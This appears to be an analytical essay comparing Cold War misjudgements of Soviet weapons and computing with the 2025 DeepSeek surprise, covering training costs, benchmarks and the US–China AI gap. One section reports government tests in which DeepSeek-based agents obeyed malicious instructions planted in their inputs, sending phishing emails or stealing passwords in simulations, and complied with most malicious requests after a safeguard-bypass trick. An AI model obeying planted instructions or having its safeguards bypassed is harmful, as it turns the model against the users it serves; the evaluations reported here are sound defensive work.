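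Team B gave more weight to "soft" evidence, including Soviet military writings and political doctrine, and concluded that the Soviets sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It cited the missile build-up, a civil defence programme and more than 700 military facilities protected against nuclear attack. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

They had good reason to consult Soviet writings, but much of their physical evidence was consistent with more than one intention. A government that only wanted to deter an attack would also protect its command posts, so that it could retaliate. Military planners may prepare to fight a war that their political leaders consider hopeless.

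Later Soviet evidence supports this distinction. John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. They found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. They also found that the Soviet defence industry had pushed for more weapons than the military had requested. The interviewees had reasons to present their side as cautious, but Soviet archival records also show that the Americans overestimated Soviet capability. Pavel Podvig uses these records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) to show that American estimates substantially exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Without that accuracy, the Soviets could not have carried out the attack that many in Washington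 feared, which would have destroyed most American missiles in their silos.

Warhead forecasts were also too high. Podvig cites forecasts that the Soviets would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1990, when the two governments exchanged figures for a new arms treaty, the Soviets declared about 6,600.

### Backfire bombers and submarine detection

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, was a Soviet swing-wing bomber. According to The Space Review, it was almost entirely new, and its designation was a political ruse to make it seem like a version of the older Tu-22. Most US intelligence agencies estimated that it could reach a target about 2,800 miles away and return without refuelling. The CIA's newest analysis put the figure at 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, which made raids on the United States look much less likely.

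Team B thought the argument missed the point, because every observed Backfire could refuel in the air, and two refuellings would extend its range beyond 7,000 miles. The team acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers, seldom practised refuelling, flew fairly short missions and based the aircraft within reach of Europe and China. But it noted that they already had a newer, smaller strike aircraft for attacking NATO, and suggested that Backfires might be meant for both roles.

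The Soviets then had just over 20 Backfires in service. Team B expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", and thought an expansion of the factory might allow even more. Reaching 500 would have required building more than 60 a year. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Jimmy Carter that the Soviets were building 30 a year and would not increase the rate. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote a history of Team B, gives the actual number in 1984 as 235, which fits that rate. The Soviets also never built the tanker fleet they would have needed for regular missions to the United States.

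The forecast about submarines was vaguer and harder to test. The United States relied on missile submarines because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the agencies judged that this was unlikely to change within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had invested heavily since the mid-1960s in ways of finding submarines without sound, such as detecting their wakes or magnetic effects. It wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems that the Americans had not recognised.

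The Soviets put wake sensors on some of their attack submarines, so Team B was right that such equipment could exist. But a sensor that helps one submarine follow a nearby wake can't search an ocean, and no evidence has emerged that the Soviets could find the American missile submarines as a group. The agencies' ten-year forecast appears to have been correct. Team B's claim that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero" was reasonable, but it had also treated Soviet spending as a reason to suspect success.

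It made a similar inference about lasers and particle beams for missile defence, and thought the scale of the Soviet effort was "difficult to overestimate". In July 1989 Soviet officials let American scientists visit a laser site at Sary Shagan that the Pentagon had described as a possible weapon. The visitors found lasers far too weak to destroy a missile or satellite.

### Where the CIA had been too low

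Senator Malcolm Wallop, in his separate views in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, defended Team B by pointing to a decade of mistaken estimates of the Soviet missile force rather than to the Backfire bomber. The intelligence agencies had said the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When the Soviets approached that number, the agencies said they were unlikely to exceed it by much. When they exceeded it by a good deal, the agencies said they would not seek decisive superiority. Wallop also objected that the committee had examined the procedures without asking which side was right, although the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy.

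The agencies also underestimated how many medium bombers and tankers the Soviet long-range air force would keep. In 1964 they forecast a cut from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but Team B noted that the force still had 650 in mid-1976. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of national output that the Soviets spent on defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The earlier estimate had greatly understated the burden on the Soviet economy. The increase reflected higher costs for the same weapons, not additional weapons, because the CIA had found that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought.

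Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that a similar exercise in 1962 would sensibly have used people who had doubted the missile gap. His comparison is fair, but it supports using sceptics to find weaknesses in an estimate rather than accepting their conclusions. Senator Gary Hart considered the exercise a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker, and pointed out that agencies could already record dissents. The committee welcomed outside criticism, but thought the selection of members had settled the result in advance.

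The CIA director's staff reached a similar verdict in the 1977 CIA draft. They said Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented", and called its charge of consistent underestimation far too simplistic. But they accepted the charge of mirror-imaging. They thought analysts who had read more Soviet military writing in the 1960s would have seen the missile force as an extension of Russian artillery, and so expected the Soviets to want more missiles than their opponent. They attributed the low forecasts to weak analysis rather than political pressure.

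This was a good diagnosis of the 1960s, but it came as the Soviet build-up was slowing. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half the earlier rate, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The agency had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s, but an internal review in 1989 found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had regularly overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their intercontinental forces.

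### A MiG-25 in Japan

Western observers could learn a good deal about the MiG-25 fighter without inspecting one, and most of it was true. The Soviets displayed it near Moscow in July 1967. That October a stripped-down version averaged about 2,980 kilometres an hour around a 500-kilometre course, nearly 2.8 times the speed of sound. In 1971 reconnaissance versions began flying over Israeli-held Sinai, where Israeli fighters could not catch them. Radar reportedly tracked one at 3.2 times the speed of sound.

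The photographs of the MiG-25 showed huge air intakes and large wings. A large wing usually helps a fighter turn if the aircraft is not too heavy. Many analysts assumed that the Soviets had kept the weight down with titanium, as the Americans had in their fastest aircraft, so the MiG-25 seemed able to outrun and outmanoeuvre any Western aircraft. In 1973 the secretary of the US Air Force, Robert Seamans, called it probably the best interceptor in production, and the Air Force cited it when arguing for its new fighter, the F-15.

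On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air defence pilot, flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Japanese and American engineers took the aircraft apart, and Japan returned it in crates in November. The engineers found that the airframe was mostly a heavy nickel-steel alloy, with titanium only in some of the hottest places, and that the aircraft needed its large wings to lift the weight. The radar was powerful but used vacuum tubes, and it could not pick out a low-flying aircraft against the ground.

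In *MiG Pilot* (1980), the journalist John Barron reports Belenko's statements that pilots had orders not to exceed Mach 2.5, that the aircraft could fight only about 300 kilometres from base, and that it could not turn hard with full tanks. The Mach 3.2 flight had ruined the aircraft's engines. The Soviets had designed it to climb quickly and intercept fast, high-flying American bombers and reconnaissance aircraft, a job that did not require dogfighting. The speed records were accurate, but they did not measure range or manoeuvrability.

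Some commentators then underestimated the aircraft, mocking its tubes and steel. Tubes suited a radar that needed enough power to overcome jamming, and steel withstood heat and was easier for Soviet factories to weld. The captured aircraft was also only one version, and the Soviets, knowing what the Americans had learned from it, soon produced another with a better radar. On the first night of the Gulf War in January 1991, an Iraqi MiG-25 probably shot down an American F/A-18, a much more modern fighter.

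### The cybernetics scare

Outsiders could take apart a Soviet aircraft, but they had no comparable object to examine when judging Soviet computing. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener popularised the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in machines and living things, especially through feedback. The Soviet press condemned the field in the early 1950s as a capitalist pseudoscience. After Stalin's death scientists persuaded the authorities to accept it, and by 1961 the Communist Party had promised in its new programme to use it throughout the economy.

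At the CIA, John J. Ford followed this enthusiasm closely. According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's "InterNyet" (2008), the agency set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and its reports mentioned plans for a "unified information network". The idea alarmed people in the White House. The main weakness of a planned economy was that planners in Moscow could not keep track of it, and computers might fix this if they could collect data from every factory and adjust production continuously.

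On 20 October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who advised President Kennedy, wrote to Attorney General Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would bring "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole industries with computers that taught themselves, and that if Americans continued to neglect cybernetics, "we are finished". The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel of experts to investigate.

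Soviet interest in cybernetics was real, but the word misled outsiders about its scale. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), Gerovitch shows that Soviet scientists adopted the language of cybernetics in biology, linguistics, physiology and economics, which made their work sound objective and helped protect it from ideological attack. An American who counted institutes and publications on "cybernetics" would therefore have included much research that had little to do with building computers or controlling factories.

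Soviet officials also announced plans that they had not agreed to carry out. Anatoly Kitov, a military computing specialist, had proposed in 1959 that civilian planners share a network of military computers. The military rejected the idea, and he lost his post and his party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. His design, described in Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), had a central computer in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Glushkov expected the project to take decades and warned the government that it would cost more than the space and atomic programmes combined.

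Besides being expensive, the network would have let one organisation see what every ministry produced and spent. The Central Statistical Administration and the planning agency both wanted to control it, while ministries and factory managers had good reasons to hide their real capacity. News of the American ARPANET, which made its first connection in 1969, helped revive official interest. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, might have supported him, but both were absent.

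Glushkov recalled that finance minister Vasily Garbuzov said he had seen computers work well enough on a poultry farm, where they switched lights and music on and off to make the hens lay more eggs. The Politburo approved more computers for individual ministries but not the national network. Much of this story comes from Glushkov's recollections, so it may exaggerate his opponents' pettiness, but both historians describe the wider conflict between Soviet agencies.

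By 1970, the date in Schlesinger's warning, the Soviet Union had no self-teaching industrial system and had decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The American forecast was proved wrong by the passage of time rather than by a defector or a photograph. Ford had been right that Soviet scientists wanted a national network, but he could not tell from published plans whether rival ministries would let them build it. During the 1970s each ministry installed its own systems, many of which could not exchange data with the others, and Glushkov was still campaigning for a single network when he died in 1982.

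## DeepSeek, 2024–2025

In 1962 American officials overrated Soviet computing because they believed published plans. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with work it had been publishing for more than a year. On 20 January it released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1, one of the best models from the American company OpenAI, on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later US technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value. Many people who had underestimated DeepSeek's engineers then overestimated their achievement, especially by thinking it had cost less than it did.

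### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. The A100 is a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. It comes from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. Patel and his colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, and had been writing about DeepSeek for months before most Americans heard of it.

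Chinese media profiles of DeepSeek in its first year described its plan to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. From October 2023, DeepSeek used X and YouTube to discuss its research. The investment consultant Angelo Calvello points out in Institutional Investor that it had published more than ten papers before the one on R1.

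In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 language model. While a language model answers, it stores a record of the conversation, which takes up more of the chip's memory as the conversation grows. V2's designers compressed this record, saving about 93 percent by Patel and colleagues' estimate, which made the model much cheaper to run. In June a Bloomberg columnist wrote that another DeepSeek model had impressed engineers around the world with its programming. At about the same time, the chief scientist of an American start-up told the *Financial Times* that DeepSeek's design was very unusual and let it match several well-known American models at lower cost. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used the company's chatbot that autumn, and in November DeepSeek released a public preview of its R1 model.

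DeepSeek released V3 and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) in late December. The report claimed that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, and gave the training cost that would alarm investors a month later. It also mentioned that DeepSeek had used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning, so anyone who read it knew that R1 existed and worked well enough to help train another model.

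Some of this evidence, such as the Reddit posts and obscure blog that Calvello also cites, looks stronger in hindsight, because enthusiasts praise many models that never matter. Good information was also scarce in China. On 26 January 2025 an investor there gathered dozens of AI researchers and investors for a private discussion of DeepSeek, and a summary translated by ChinaTalk describes a "relative dearth of high-quality information" about the company. The models were much better evidence than the press profiles, because outsiders could download and test them.

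### The market fall and the surprise

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts puts the day's loss across US technology stocks at $1 trillion. Roberts attributes the loss to investors concluding that developers needed less computing power to build a competitive model than they had thought, and that American AI companies would face stronger Chinese competition.

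Neither conclusion depended on new information, since V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. But by then the public had discovered DeepSeek's free app, which within days was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. DeepSeek also charged other companies just $2.19 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output, compared with $60 for o1, according to S&P Global. That July, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) recalled in *DeepSeek Debrief* the fear that such prices would turn AI models into a cheap commodity. However, a low price is weak evidence of low cost, and SemiAnalysis suspected that DeepSeek was forgoing profit on R1 to win customers.

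Investors' fears about competition were better founded than their fears about demand for chips. If each model needs fewer chips, developers may train larger models and sell AI to more people, and total demand for chips can rise. Several commentators compared this to coal in the nineteenth century. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Patel and colleagues already saw rental prices rising for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. By late June 2025 Nvidia's shares had passed their January high.

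The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the fall. President Donald Trump said it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". Neither Trump nor Altman said he was surprised. The Cipher Brief states that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading AI developers, but it names none of them.

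### Whether American intelligence failed

The Cipher Brief infers from this surprise that the intelligence agencies had not given a proper warning. It argues that they concentrated on traditional military threats and gave too little attention to commercial technology. It also says that intelligence officers had to go through a heavy bureaucratic process before talking to American companies, because the agencies treated such contact as foreign intelligence collection. The article recommends regular assessments of new technologies, more collection on Chinese industry and easier contact with companies.

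The proposals are sensible, but they don't show that the agencies missed DeepSeek. The article concedes that the agencies' work is mostly classified. An official can also be surprised by something that analysts described in a paper he never read. After Sputnik, newspapers accused the CIA of a failure, although the agency had forecast a Soviet satellite for 1957.

Some of the missed clues would also have been hard to use. The article mentions DeepSeek's 1,950-square-metre office and Hangzhou's vouchers for computing power, worth up to about $34 million a year, but other Chinese start-ups had offices and subsidies too. Testing V2 in May 2024 would have been a better way to single out DeepSeek, and would have required no secret source.

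Calvello blames assumptions rather than missing information. He thinks Americans believed that their lead was too large to close, that only companies with billions of dollars could compete, and that restrictions on chip exports would hold China back. People who believed this had little reason to read a Chinese company's technical papers.

### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using Nvidia H800 chips. The V3 report measures the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each trillion tokens took 180,000.

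| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training (14.8 × 180,000) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With 2,048 chips, the main stage would have taken about 54 days. The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not actually pay the total. At $3, the total would have been $8.4 million. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries, because it covers only the use of chips.

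Outsiders can check whether the GPU-hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it divides many of them among specialised "experts" and uses only 37 billion for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This comes to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, and about a sixth of its maximum for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that V3 used for much of the work. Neither rate is suspiciously high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. These checks can't prove how much text DeepSeek used, but they show that its claim is plausible without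 extraordinary efficiency or a hidden supercomputer.

### What the whole company spent

Many commentators compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were raising, but those billions also paid for research, staff, failed experiments and chips to serve customers. Patel and colleagues liken this to treating the price of one component as the cost of the whole product. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training they put at tens of millions of dollars. RUSI gives $78 million for GPT-4o without a source. Stanford University's 2024 *AI Index* has a matching estimate for the older GPT-4, so RUSI may have attributed the figure to the wrong model.

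Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. They thought about 10,000 were H100s, the standard version, and about 10,000 were H800s, which calculate as fast but transfer data between chips more slowly. They did not itemise the rest, but pointed to large orders for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) mentions outside estimates that the model cost about $100 million, including engineering and other accumulated costs.

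| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Final training of V3, at an assumed rent | $5.6 million |
| Outside estimates, from Goodrich | The model, with engineering and other accumulated costs | about $100 million |
| Patel and colleagues | GPUs bought over the company's history | more than $500 million |
| Patel and colleagues | All servers | about $1.6 billion |
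| Patel and colleagues | Operating the servers | $944 million |

These figures differ by a factor of nearly 300, but they measure different things and so do not necessarily contradict one another. DeepSeek's figure is more reliable because the company explained its calculation and outsiders could check the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis relied on its own commercial model of chip supply, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the result. The large estimates are good evidence that DeepSeek was not a "side project" run on a few million dollars, though they do not reliably show exactly how much it spent.

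### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It was a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek's engineers first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from V3 and using problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and the program gave each one a reward, r. The engineers then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

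A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then about +1.7 for a right attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The method saved computing power because it needed no second model to predict how well each attempt should do. For R1 itself, the engineers added examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks.

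The first version of the R1 paper omitted the amount of computing power used in training. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the true amount would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with the costs in its supplement. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the same account in an appendix. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

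R1's additional training therefore took only about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3. Peer reviewers can question such figures, but they don't audit a company's accounts. If this one is right, SemiAnalysis was wrong to suspect that DeepSeek had hidden a very large computing bill for R1. But some news reports then presented $294,000 as the cost of the whole model, repeating January's mistake in a more extreme form. The sum leaves out the training of V3, on which R1 was built, and trial runs with a smaller model on A100 chips.

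American critics also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its ability. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek denies deliberately using synthetic data in V3's main training, but acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. V3 probably learned something from those answers, but that can't fully explain R1. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek's engineers could not simply have copied it.

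### Faster than expected, but not level

Goodrich says that before January 2025, American companies thought they were two years ahead of their Chinese rivals. DeepSeek's releases suggest a much shorter lag. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, which it roughly matched on many tests, and R1 came out four months after the preview of o1. Goodrich put the American lead at three to six months and thought the two countries might be level.

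The claim that R1 was as good as o1 was harder to defend. In the R1 paper, the two models had nearly equal scores on some tests, but o1 was clearly ahead on others.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
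| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so R1's lead over o1 on that test was a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China. DeepSeek's paper includes several tests on which R1 did not lead, although Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left such tests out.

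o1 was also not the best American model in existence. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced much higher scores for its successor, o3, though it did not release the model until April. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that SemiAnalysis considered about as good and cheaper to use, and few people outside the industry had noticed.

DeepSeek's efficiency was impressive but partly followed a trend. SemiAnalysis cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the factor may be ten. At those rates, the requirement would fall by a factor of about two to four in the seven months after GPT-4o's release. A competent developer should therefore have been able to match GPT-4o in December 2024 for less than OpenAI had spent, though few people had expected that developer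 to be Chinese.

### The American government's tests

The US government published its own comparison on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

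The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model in the comparison, on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and computer security, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, one American model cost 35 percent less on average across 13 performance tests to reach a similar level. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini.

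The largest differences were in security. The testers ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and planted malicious instructions in the material they processed. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those based on leading American models, and in simulations some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

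Press coverage pointed out some limits of CAISI's evaluation. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week. DeepSeek also cut its prices by more than half then, which could have reversed the finding on cost. CAISI had to design its own test of political narratives because no standard one existed. MeriTalk (2025) observed that the comparison left out Grok, an American model with a record of producing misinformation. MeriTalk also misreported the cost result, writing that DeepSeek cost 35 percent more. If the American model cost 35 percent less, DeepSeek cost about 54 percent more.

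The sponsor had an interest in the outcome. The evaluation responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted the evaluation's use of the phrase "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The tests are evidence of an American lead and of serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards, but they cannot establish that foreign AI in general is dangerous. However, anyone with enough chips can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests. In its own paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as only moderate and warned that users might get around the model's safeguards.

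CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. In 2026 NIST judged DeepSeek's next major model, V4, to be about eight months behind the leading American models.

### How far R1 resembled Sputnik

Like Sputnik, R1 followed public announcements that few people had noticed, and it led people to draw conclusions about things they had not seen. Sputnik proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and many Americans inferred that they also had a missile force. After R1 proved that DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model, many investors inferred that a company could now build one for a few million dollars.

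The Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek caught up with a model that Americans were already selling. RUSI says a true Sputnik moment would require China to surpass the United States, and finds few meaningful parallels between the two events. CSIS says Sputnik owed little to American technology, while DeepSeek depended on American chips and built on published American research.

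The clearest difference from Sputnik is secrecy. The Soviets let the world hear the satellite's signal but kept the rocket's design secret. DeepSeek published R1's methods and released its weights under a licence that let anyone use, change or sell the model. American companies could run it on their own servers within days and copy any technique they found useful. Outsiders could therefore correct mistakes about R1's ability much faster than their predecessors could learn about Soviet missiles.

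CSIS also thinks the Chinese government probably orchestrated R1's release, because three other Chinese companies announced strong models shortly before the Lunar New Year. But the companies might have wanted to finish before the holiday. Goodrich thinks the date may have been a coincidence and says DeepSeek has no strong connection to the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did meet China's premier on the day of the release, which shows that officials were interested in the company but not that they controlled it.

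Western opinion of China's AI had swung once before. In Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, Alice Han recalls that around 2018 many observers thought China was winning in AI because it had more consumer data, ambitious engineers and permissive regulation. A few years later the common view was that it would probably never catch up. Han suggests that the real Sputnik moment came in 2016, when Google's AlphaGo program alarmed China by beating a human champion at Go.

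### The argument over export controls

At first, American policy changed less than the market did. Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, on 21 January, before the market fell. Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans. Members of Congress from both parties called for a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and several governments barred DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, but in July the government said it would grant licences.

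R1 also renewed debate over whether export controls worked. Calvello thinks Americans had overestimated them. He quotes the law professor Angela Zhang, who argues that strict controls forced Chinese companies to become self-reliant and so encouraged breakthroughs. CSIS criticizes the controls more mildly, arguing that they would limit how widely China could offer AI services but could not stop innovation, and that the government should target them more narrowly.

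Goodrich, RUSI and SemiAnalysis reply that the controls had not yet had time to work. The rules of October 2022 blocked the A100 and H100 but allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, which it had designed to comply with them. The US government did not block the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek could therefore buy H800s legally for a year, and it trained both V3 and R1 on them. Its success is good evidence that the first rules were too loose, but little evidence of how well the stricter ones work. If SemiAnalysis was right about the 10,000 H100s, either enforcement had also failed or some of the chips were outside China.

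The V3 report offers some support for Zhang. The H800's main handicap was slow communication between chips. DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the delay by writing software that let the chips exchange data while they calculated. The controls plausibly encouraged that work. But engineers with plenty of chips also want to use them efficiently, and American companies could apply the published methods to much larger clusters.

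DeepSeek also behaved like a company short of chips. Liang had named access to them as its biggest challenge. After R1's release, the company had to limit new registrations. It blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thinks a lack of computing power was the more likely cause. In an essay that January, Amodei argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual trend, and that controls had therefore become more important. His company competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in stricter controls. But as his argument implies, V3 and R1 could not show how good a model DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as its American rivals.

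## What outsiders can tell about Chinese AI in 2026

By 2026 outsiders could download and run many of the leading Chinese models, whereas American analysts had no such direct access to Soviet missiles. Estimates of how far China trailed the United States still conflicted. In May an American government centre put the gap at about eight months. In October financial analysts put it at 3 percent, and in late November a technology reporter thought the gap might have reached nine months. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes, because both countries kept releasing new models, but much of it comes from what each group chose to measure.

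### Four ways of measuring the gap

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to NIST, its duties include assessing international competition in AI. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two used non-public tasks, so developers were unlikely to have trained their models on the answers.

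DeepSeek's own results placed V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two had mostly chosen different tests, so they could disagree without either misreporting a score, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its selection more trustworthy than a developer's.

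To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the five fields. It reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

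Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at computer security. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on a network attack it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

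AISI also tested V4 Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at such work. A model's lag can therefore differ from task to task, even within one field.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a broader capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is not between countries.

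The 3 percent figure comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at the financial research service Bloomberg Intelligence, who compared two models' scores on a public ranking called LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

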